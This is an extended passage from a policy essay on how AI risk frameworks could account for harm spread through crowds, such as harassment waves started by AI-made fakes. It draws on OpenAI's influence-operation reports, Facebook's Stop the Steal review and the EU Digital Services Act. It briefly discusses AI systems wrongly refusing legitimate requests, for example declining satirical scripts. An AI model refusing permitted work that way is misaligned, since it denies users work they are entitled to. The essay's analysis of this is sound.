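With five million viewers, the video would probably be in Category Two or Three. If the clerk resigns, a researcher could argue for Category Six, because her resignation is a concrete action. The 400 threats are harder to classify because the video does not call for violence, and Nimmo's short definition leaves open whether threats from viewers count.

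The scale uses public evidence, so it works well for comparing operations while they are still running, but it is a poor measure of harm to one person. If all 20,000 hostile messages came from one forum and stayed on one platform, they would be in Category One, while a call for violence that ten people read would be in Category Six. The categories are also ranks, so an assessor cannot add them up or say that Category Four is twice as harmful as Category Two.

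OpenAI put an operation about technology and tariffs in its lowest category because the activity stayed on one platform. It placed the public part of another operation at the low end of Category Two but had too little evidence to grade the covert part. It rated the Russian operation behind the six posts at the top of Category Three. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that in October 2026 the company rated two campaigns 4 and 5, the first campaigns it had described as high-impact.

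A campaign can get a high grade even if AI did little of the damage. The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* used invented journalists and a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's output was apparently original work by local employees who did not know that Russians ran it. To find AI's marginal effect, an assessor would have to estimate how far the material would have spread without ChatGPT.

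*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need a large audience but not those that work through personal relationships or small communities. Anthropic raised the same concern in April 2025, after finding a business that ran fake political personas for clients. Harassment poses the same problem, because its most important audience may be one person.

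### Facebook's review of "Stop the Steal"

A platform can observe much more of a crowd than an AI developer can, but Facebook still misjudged Stop the Steal, a movement built on the false claim that the 2020 American presidential election had been stolen from Donald Trump. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook staff reviewed how the movement had grown on the platform. BuzzFeed News published the full text of their review that year, and NPR (2021) reported that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had included it in her disclosures to American regulators.

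The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night. Facebook removed it because its comments contained a lot of hatred and incitement, but new groups quickly took its place. Staff judged each group or page separately and could remove one only after it had broken enough rules. They could rarely act on individual posts and comments, because these tended not to break the rules even when hateful and violent ones surrounded them. The reviewers concluded that the harm was "more than the sum of its parts".

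They found that 67% of new members had joined through invitations, and that 0.3% of inviters had sent 30% of the invitations. If all invitations were equally likely to succeed, those inviters brought in about a fifth of the members. But a third of members joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people. The movement was therefore partly an organised campaign and partly a crowd that grew by itself, which made it hard to deal with as either.

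Of the 6,450 people who used the movement's language most, 4,025 had direct contact with one another. The staff then mapped a wider network of people who used this language and interacted with them. Its members posted 33% more hate speech and 31% more violent or inciting content than the surrounding community. The reviewers called this situation "coordinated authentic harm". Facebook had few rules for it because most of the organisers were real people using their own identities.

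The reviewers applied these lessons to a later movement, the Patriot Party. When Facebook removed a group and many of its members joined another, they temporarily restricted the second group. They credited this with stopping the movement before it spread widely, but they had no comparison, and it might have failed anyway. They also suspected that removing Stop the Steal groups had helped the Patriot Party by weakening a competitor.

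The review was written with hindsight. It acknowledges that after the election, staff could not easily tell an organised attack on the result from frightened people exercising their right to speak. They wondered whether they were seeing another Pantsuit Nation, a huge group of Hillary Clinton's supporters that had grown in 2016. The review also notes that democratic and human rights movements may use similar methods to recruit quickly. Because fast growth and many invitations were not enough to identify a dangerous movement, staff also looked for hatred, incitement and links to militias. The review does not estimate how many people would have gone to the Capitol without Facebook.

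### What one incident stands for

Looking at a whole movement also creates a counting problem, because somebody has to decide where it begins and ends. Public collections of reports of harm involving AI, such as the AI Incident Database, have the same problem. They group reports of the same event into one entry, which might describe a fake picture of one pupil or an app that people used on thousands. The campaign against the clerk could be one entry, or 400 if an editor counted each threat separately. An editor could also treat 200 similar campaigns as one continuing problem.

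The number of entries can therefore fall when harm rises, or rise when harm falls. If a database adds ten entries about single victims one year and one entry about an app with 10,000 victims the next, entries fall by 90% while the number of known victims rises a thousandfold. News coverage distorts the count further, because reporters are more likely to hear about a famous victim than about a private person who tells nobody.

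Developers' case studies vary just as much in scope. In OpenAI's February report, a romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month counts as one case. The Chinese operations also count as one, although they included the failed campaign in Japan and the harassment of many dissidents.

Different parts of Facebook labelled removals inconsistently, so staff struggled to identify repeat offenders or follow a movement as it changed. The company also treated Stop the Steal and the later "Storm the Capitol" events under different rules, so violations in one did not count towards penalties in the other. Outside researchers lack a common measure of impact too. EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation, compared several ways of assessing disinformation and found that they describe impact in different terms.

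### What developers can see and the cost of looking further

An AI company can read users' requests, the model's answers and account information. In the clerk's case, it could find the request for fake footage and perhaps link it to similar requests. It would not see the video spreading on another company's platform or the threats sent by email and phone.

In the Chinese case, OpenAI learned about the harassment because a user happened to ask ChatGPT to polish his reports. It then searched public websites for matching activity but said it could not check every claim, because some evidence was available only to platforms and some activity took place offline. The reports also mentioned Chinese models that the teams ran on their own computers, which normally means that the models' developers receive none of the prompts. OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release rather than test for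 it beforehand, but monitoring depends on evidence that the company often lacks.

Companies could learn more by sharing data or reading more private communication, but this would expose many innocent people. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes harassment in private messages as highly dependent on context and the relationship between the people involved. The same words may be a joke between friends or a threat from a former partner. To distinguish the two, software has to examine the surrounding conversation, including what the victim wrote. Facebook's map of Stop the Steal also drew on records of who had messaged whom, so a similar map of a peaceful protest would reveal its organisers and their contacts.

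Relying on complaints from the public would involve less surveillance, but harassers can make complaints too. According to the user OpenAI banned, Chinese operators insulted a critic, Hui Bo, until he argued back, then filed thousands of reports accusing him of breaking X's rules. OpenAI could not confirm that they filed the reports, but in November 2025 it found that X had restricted his account and that a search for his name returned several accounts impersonating him.

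## Ways to include crowd-mediated harm in risk frameworks

Even if a developer knew everything about the campaign against the clerk, it would still need a rule for deciding what to do about it. The table lists four possible designs. Companies already follow something close to the first, and the European Union applies the last to very large platforms.

| Design | What the developer measures | What triggers action | Who checks |
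|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow framework plus usage policy | Requests and accounts that break the rules | A breach by a user | Mostly the company itself |
| Cumulative count | Deaths, injuries and losses across many cases | The total for a set period passes a limit | A regulator with access to police records |
| Separate tier | Test results before release; campaigns, threats and resignations afterwards | A limit written for this kind of harm | An outside evaluator |
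| Periodic audit | Risks from the design and use of the whole service | The assessment identifies a serious risk | Independent auditors, regulators and researchers |

### Narrow frameworks with better monitoring

Under the first design, catastrophic-risk frameworks would change little, and a company could still respond to 200 campaigns like the clerk's just by closing 200 accounts.

Without changing its framework, a company could publish how many people ask for fake footage of real officials, how many of those requests the model refuses, and how many campaigns investigators later confirm. Outsiders would then notice if the number of campaigns rose from 10 to 200, though the company would still not have to respond.

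The main advantage is speed. X restricted Grok's image generation about a week after requests surged, while regulators still had cases open months later. But no published limit had required the company to act sooner.

### Adding up harm over time

The second design keeps the severity threshold but lets many small events count towards it. Suppose a law kept California's figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured but dropped the single-incident requirement. In the worked example, 200 campaigns a year led to 132 attacks, 32 of which would not have happened without AI. If each attack killed or seriously injured one person, the time needed to pass 50 would depend on whether the law counted all 132 attacks or only those 32.

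| What the law counts | Casualties per year | Time to pass 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks that follow AI-assisted campaigns | 132 | Under 5 months |
| Only the attacks that AI added | 32 | About 19 months |
| Only those added by one company, if three-quarters of its users would have switched to a rival | 8 | Just over 6 years |
| The attacks that AI added, if viewers are 20 times less likely to attack | 1.6 | About 31 years |

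With a limit of 50 a year, only the first way of counting would trigger action. A regulator and a developer could agree on every fact about the attacks and still disagree about whether the developer had exceeded the limit, so the law would have to specify whether it meant total or marginal harm, and whose.

A risk framework would also need a rule for which events to count together. US federal stalking law defines a "course of conduct" as two or more acts that show a continuity of purpose. That definition would cover one man who made videos of 50 clerks, but not 50 strangers who each made one. A yearly total for each product avoids this problem because the cases only need to involve the same tool.

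A regulator would have to do most of the checking, since the developer cannot see police files. The count also comes late, because by the time it reaches 50 the victims are already dead or injured. A lower warning level, such as ten casualties, would prompt an earlier review, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model would still have to rely on a forecast.

### How gradual harm could become catastrophic

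Fifty casualties in a year is a serious harm but hardly a catastrophe for a whole society. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a reason to take gradual harms seriously even in a framework meant for the worst outcomes. She calls a risk decisive if it leads to disaster through an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that interact and weaken a society's ability to cope, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

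The clerk's resignation could be one of these smaller disruptions. If enough experienced officials left, election offices would make more mistakes. Those mistakes would make accusations of fraud more believable, and the accusations would drive out more officials. A disputed national result might then cause a crisis that a well-staffed system would have contained.

Whether this happens depends on how fast a society recovers. In the worked example, AI led to 32 extra resignations a year. If officials filled half of the empty posts each year, vacancies would level off at 64, which a large country could manage. If threats put off so many candidates that only a tenth were filled each year, vacancies would level off at 320. If those vacancies made elections run less smoothly and provoked more threats, they might not level off.

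Kasirzadeh shows that such a gradual path to catastrophe is coherent, but not that it is likely. Societies repair themselves by protecting officials, training replacements and learning to distrust fakes. Her argument also counts against using a simple casualty total, which would miss the resignations. An assessor who took accumulative risk seriously would track vacancies, how quickly they were filled, and whether they were concentrated in a few closely contested places.

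### A separate tier with its own limits

A developer could put these measures in a separate tier, so that 400 threats would not be ranked on the same scale as a pandemic. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are the closest equivalent in current frameworks, though none yet covers manipulation.

For the clerk's case, testers might ask the generator for realistic footage of named officials committing crimes. If it complied with more than 1% of these requests, the company would have to fix it before release. After release, ten confirmed campaigns in three months might require the company to switch off realistic video of officials until an outside evaluator had checked a remedy. These numbers are illustrative. The conditions apply to one feature, so the company could keep selling the rest of the product, which makes the tier easier to accept than a rule blocking the whole model.

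Two American nonprofits, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the research institute Data & Society, argued for looking beyond such tests in their comments on the first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guidelines. The draft acknowledged that misuse depends partly on attackers' motives and society's defences, but CDT and Data & Society thought its detailed recommendations did too little to reflect this. They argued that the chance of misuse depends on who can use a model, what those people want and what resources they have, and that the damage depends on how resilient society is. They wanted developers to consult social scientists, advocacy groups and the people most likely to become targets, from planning through to monitoring.

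Election officials could tell the generator's developer things that a test of the model would not reveal, such as that a fake is most dangerous in the week when they certify the results, or that their home addresses are public records. The developer could then tighten its limits during that week.

CDT and Data & Society also objected that the draft excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact. They argued that these problems interact with misuse. Fake intimate images, for example, disproportionately target women and LGBTQ people. Hallucination could also start a wave of harassment without any misuse, for instance if a chatbot invented a criminal record for the clerk and a user shared it in good faith.

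Consultation would improve the list of scenarios, but someone would still have to set the limit, because the people consulted may disagree. Election officials may want no fakes at all, while film-makers may want no restrictions. CDT and Data & Society asked for clearer guidance on how developers decide what risk to tolerate, and for more openness about their calculations. A tier whose limits a company sets privately would meet neither request.

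### How the Digital Services Act works

The fourth design already exists for platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 requires these services to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, their algorithms and the way people use them. The risks fall into four groups:

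- Illegal content.
- Harm to fundamental rights, including free expression.
- Harm to civic debate, elections and public security.
- Gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being.

A service must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against any systemic risk it finds, with no minimum number of victims. Independent auditors check compliance, the service publishes its assessment and the audit, and approved researchers can request data. The European Commission, which shares enforcement with national regulators, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

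The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national regulators together, published an overview of the risks that platforms and civil society groups had reported. The overview covers crowd-mediated harms far better than an AI company's framework does. It includes coordinated harassment, defamation and doxing of public figures (including civil servants), AI-generated fakes intended to stoke violence, and baseless claims of election fraud.

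If the clerk worked in the EU, a very large platform that showed the video to five million people would therefore have to consider nearly everything that happened to her. It might then slow the spread of unverified accusations or limit how many strangers can message one person in a day. The company that made the generator would usually have no such duty, unless the generator was part of a service large enough to qualify.

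### What the first assessments show

Platforms have described many risks but given outsiders little means of judging whether their safeguards work. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European pro-democracy groups Liberties and EPD, examined what seven services had published about elections and civic debate in late 2025. The companies mostly blamed "bad actors" and treated their own recommendation systems as neutral tools that such people abuse. They listed many safeguards but gave no baselines, no comparison with what would have happened without the safeguards, and no measurable outcomes. Liberties and EPD rated outsiders' ability to assess the safeguards as very weak for Meta and weak for Google and LinkedIn.

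These ratings reflect the judgement of campaigners who want platforms to change their design. But ECNL, a group that works on civil society law, reached a similar conclusion about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026). It called for assessments of specific risks instead of vague declarations, and for evidence for the platforms' claims.

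In the clerk's case, the main problem is the missing baseline. A platform could truthfully report that it had removed the video, warned viewers and suspended 300 accounts. But nobody could say whether these measures had helped without knowing how many threats similar officials received before the platform introduced them, or on platforms without them.

Auditors examined 19 services in 2024, and all but one of their reports included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Such criticism does not always change behaviour. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to verify users' ages across its site, and that its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running.

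The Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million and required it to submit a plan to remedy its failure to assess and mitigate systemic risks. *DSA tracker #10*, by datalawgy, quotes the Commission's finding that the company's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks can therefore have real consequences. But it would be much harder to prove that a platform had done too little about a harassment wave than to check whether an illegal product is still on sale.

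The newest assessments cover generative AI more fully. X had left Grok out of its earlier reports. This year, according to Scott and Jahangir, it acknowledged that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it treated the risk as coming mainly from material made elsewhere. A company reporting on itself can thus cover the right subject without addressing its own part in the harm.

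### ChatGPT's partial coverage

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to these duties in its own right. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so it has not yet had to publish an assessment.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a user who asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, which should be covered, and then discusses whom to vote for, which may not be. Similarly, a search for news about the clerk would probably be covered, but using ChatGPT to help write her a hostile letter might not be.

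In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think OpenAI's risk assessments could include conversations, because the chat function may qualify as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must assess. The designation will also let approved researchers request data, which could help with missing baselines.

ChatGPT fits awkwardly into the platform category, which the Commission could have chosen for it. Stan points out that platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, so the label might imply that a chatbot's answers are someone else's content. The video generator would raise the same difficulty. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission is now reviewing the Act, including which services it covers.

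### Competition with mass-casualty risks

People who want to keep catastrophic-risk frameworks narrow worry that new duties would take attention away from weapons. A comparison of expected deaths supports their concern. A model that created a 1% chance each year of an attack killing 10,000 people would cause 100 expected deaths a year. If one in five of the 32 attacks that AI added in the worked example killed someone, about six people would die.

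Supporters of inclusion can reply that the work need not compete for staff or money. A virologist who tests for weapons risks would not otherwise be studying harassment, and a separate tier could have its own staff and budget. This reply holds for specialists at a large company, but less well for the few executives who approve every release or for a small developer with one safety team. If the new tier delayed many releases over harms that managers considered minor, those managers could turn against safety thresholds in general. Yearly audits carry less of this risk because most would not delay a launch.

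### Uncertain estimates

A limit on expected deaths would be very hard to enforce when the plausible number of extra attacks in the worked example ranges from 0.32 to 320 a year. In comments on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended that developers not decide whether to deploy a model by comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds. They wanted the guidelines to allow for capability thresholds as well.

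A separate tier for crowd-mediated harm could base its limits on countable measures, such as the share of forbidden requests a model fulfils or the number of confirmed campaigns. Weapons thresholds also rely on indirect measures, because they are meant to prompt action before an epidemic occurs.

The comparison with weapons is weak, however, because a harassment wave can start from a crude fake or without any fake at all. Even if a generator passed every test, the number of threats might hardly fall. Countable limits can therefore justify precautions that take little effort, such as blocking fake footage of real officials, but they are a poor basis for withholding a whole model.

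### Lawful and truthful speech

A company required to reduce harm from angry crowds may find it easiest to silence whatever angers them, including accurate reporting. The European Board for Digital Services recognises this danger and warns that harm to civic debate is not "a catch-all category" for speech that makes politics unpleasant, and that people must tolerate lawful opinions they find controversial.

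A narrower rule would avoid much of the problem. It could cover fabricating footage of real people, publishing home addresses, and flooding one person with messages, none of which depends on the speaker's opinion. Angove's requirement that the speech be false would protect truthful speech more directly, but the company would have to decide what is true.

The narrow rule still leaves hard cases. Satirists make fake footage of politicians, and a reporter may need to show where an official lives to prove that he took a house as a bribe. Companies also have an incentive to refuse too much if regulators punish them for harm but never for refusing legitimate requests. Under the Digital Services Act, users whose posts are removed can appeal to the platform, an independent dispute body or a court. Someone whose chatbot declines to write a satirical script has no post to restore, so a framework for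 AI would need its own measure of wrongful refusals and a limit on them.

### Political bias

Deciding whose rhetoric endangers people is a political act. A company could reduce its discretion by starting with the targets, counting threats against officials of every party, and listing the speakers only after setting the rules. Testers could also send a model pairs of requests that differ only in the official's party. If the model refused 95% of requests for fakes of one party's clerks and 60% for the other's, the bias would be obvious.

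Equal rules can have unequal effects. CDT and Data & Society cite research in which automated filters disproportionately removed images of LGBTQ people, although no rule targeted them. If one party's supporters sent most of the threats, a neutral rule would restrict more of that party's material, and its leaders would call this censorship. They might sometimes be right, because the count depends on which officials report threats and which police forces record them. Auditors chosen by both parties could check the data, but the parties would still disagree about what result is fair.

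### Platforms and speakers

A generator's developer might argue that other people should have helped the clerk. The platform could see the video spreading and could have slowed it, the police could have traced the threats, and a popular commentator could have checked the story before sharing it. Each of them knew more about the danger to her than the developer did.

But a platform sees the video only after someone has made it, and it can argue that the problem began with the tool, much as X did when it attributed fake intimate images to other services. If each company assessed only what the others could not control, the fake might not appear in any assessment. Also, only the developer can refuse the request, mark the footage as artificial before it leaves the system, or notice that the same user has made videos of 50 other clerks.

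But the developer's argument succeeds in some cases. If the video-maker would have used an equally good rival product or ordinary editing software, a refusal would not have reduced the harm to the clerk. If the crowd formed around a true story or a rumour, as in Springfield, an AI company may have had no part in it. A duty on developers makes most sense for the harm their products add, and even then an industry-wide rule would achieve more than a promise by one company. The platform is still better placed to limit the spread of the video and the flood of messages.
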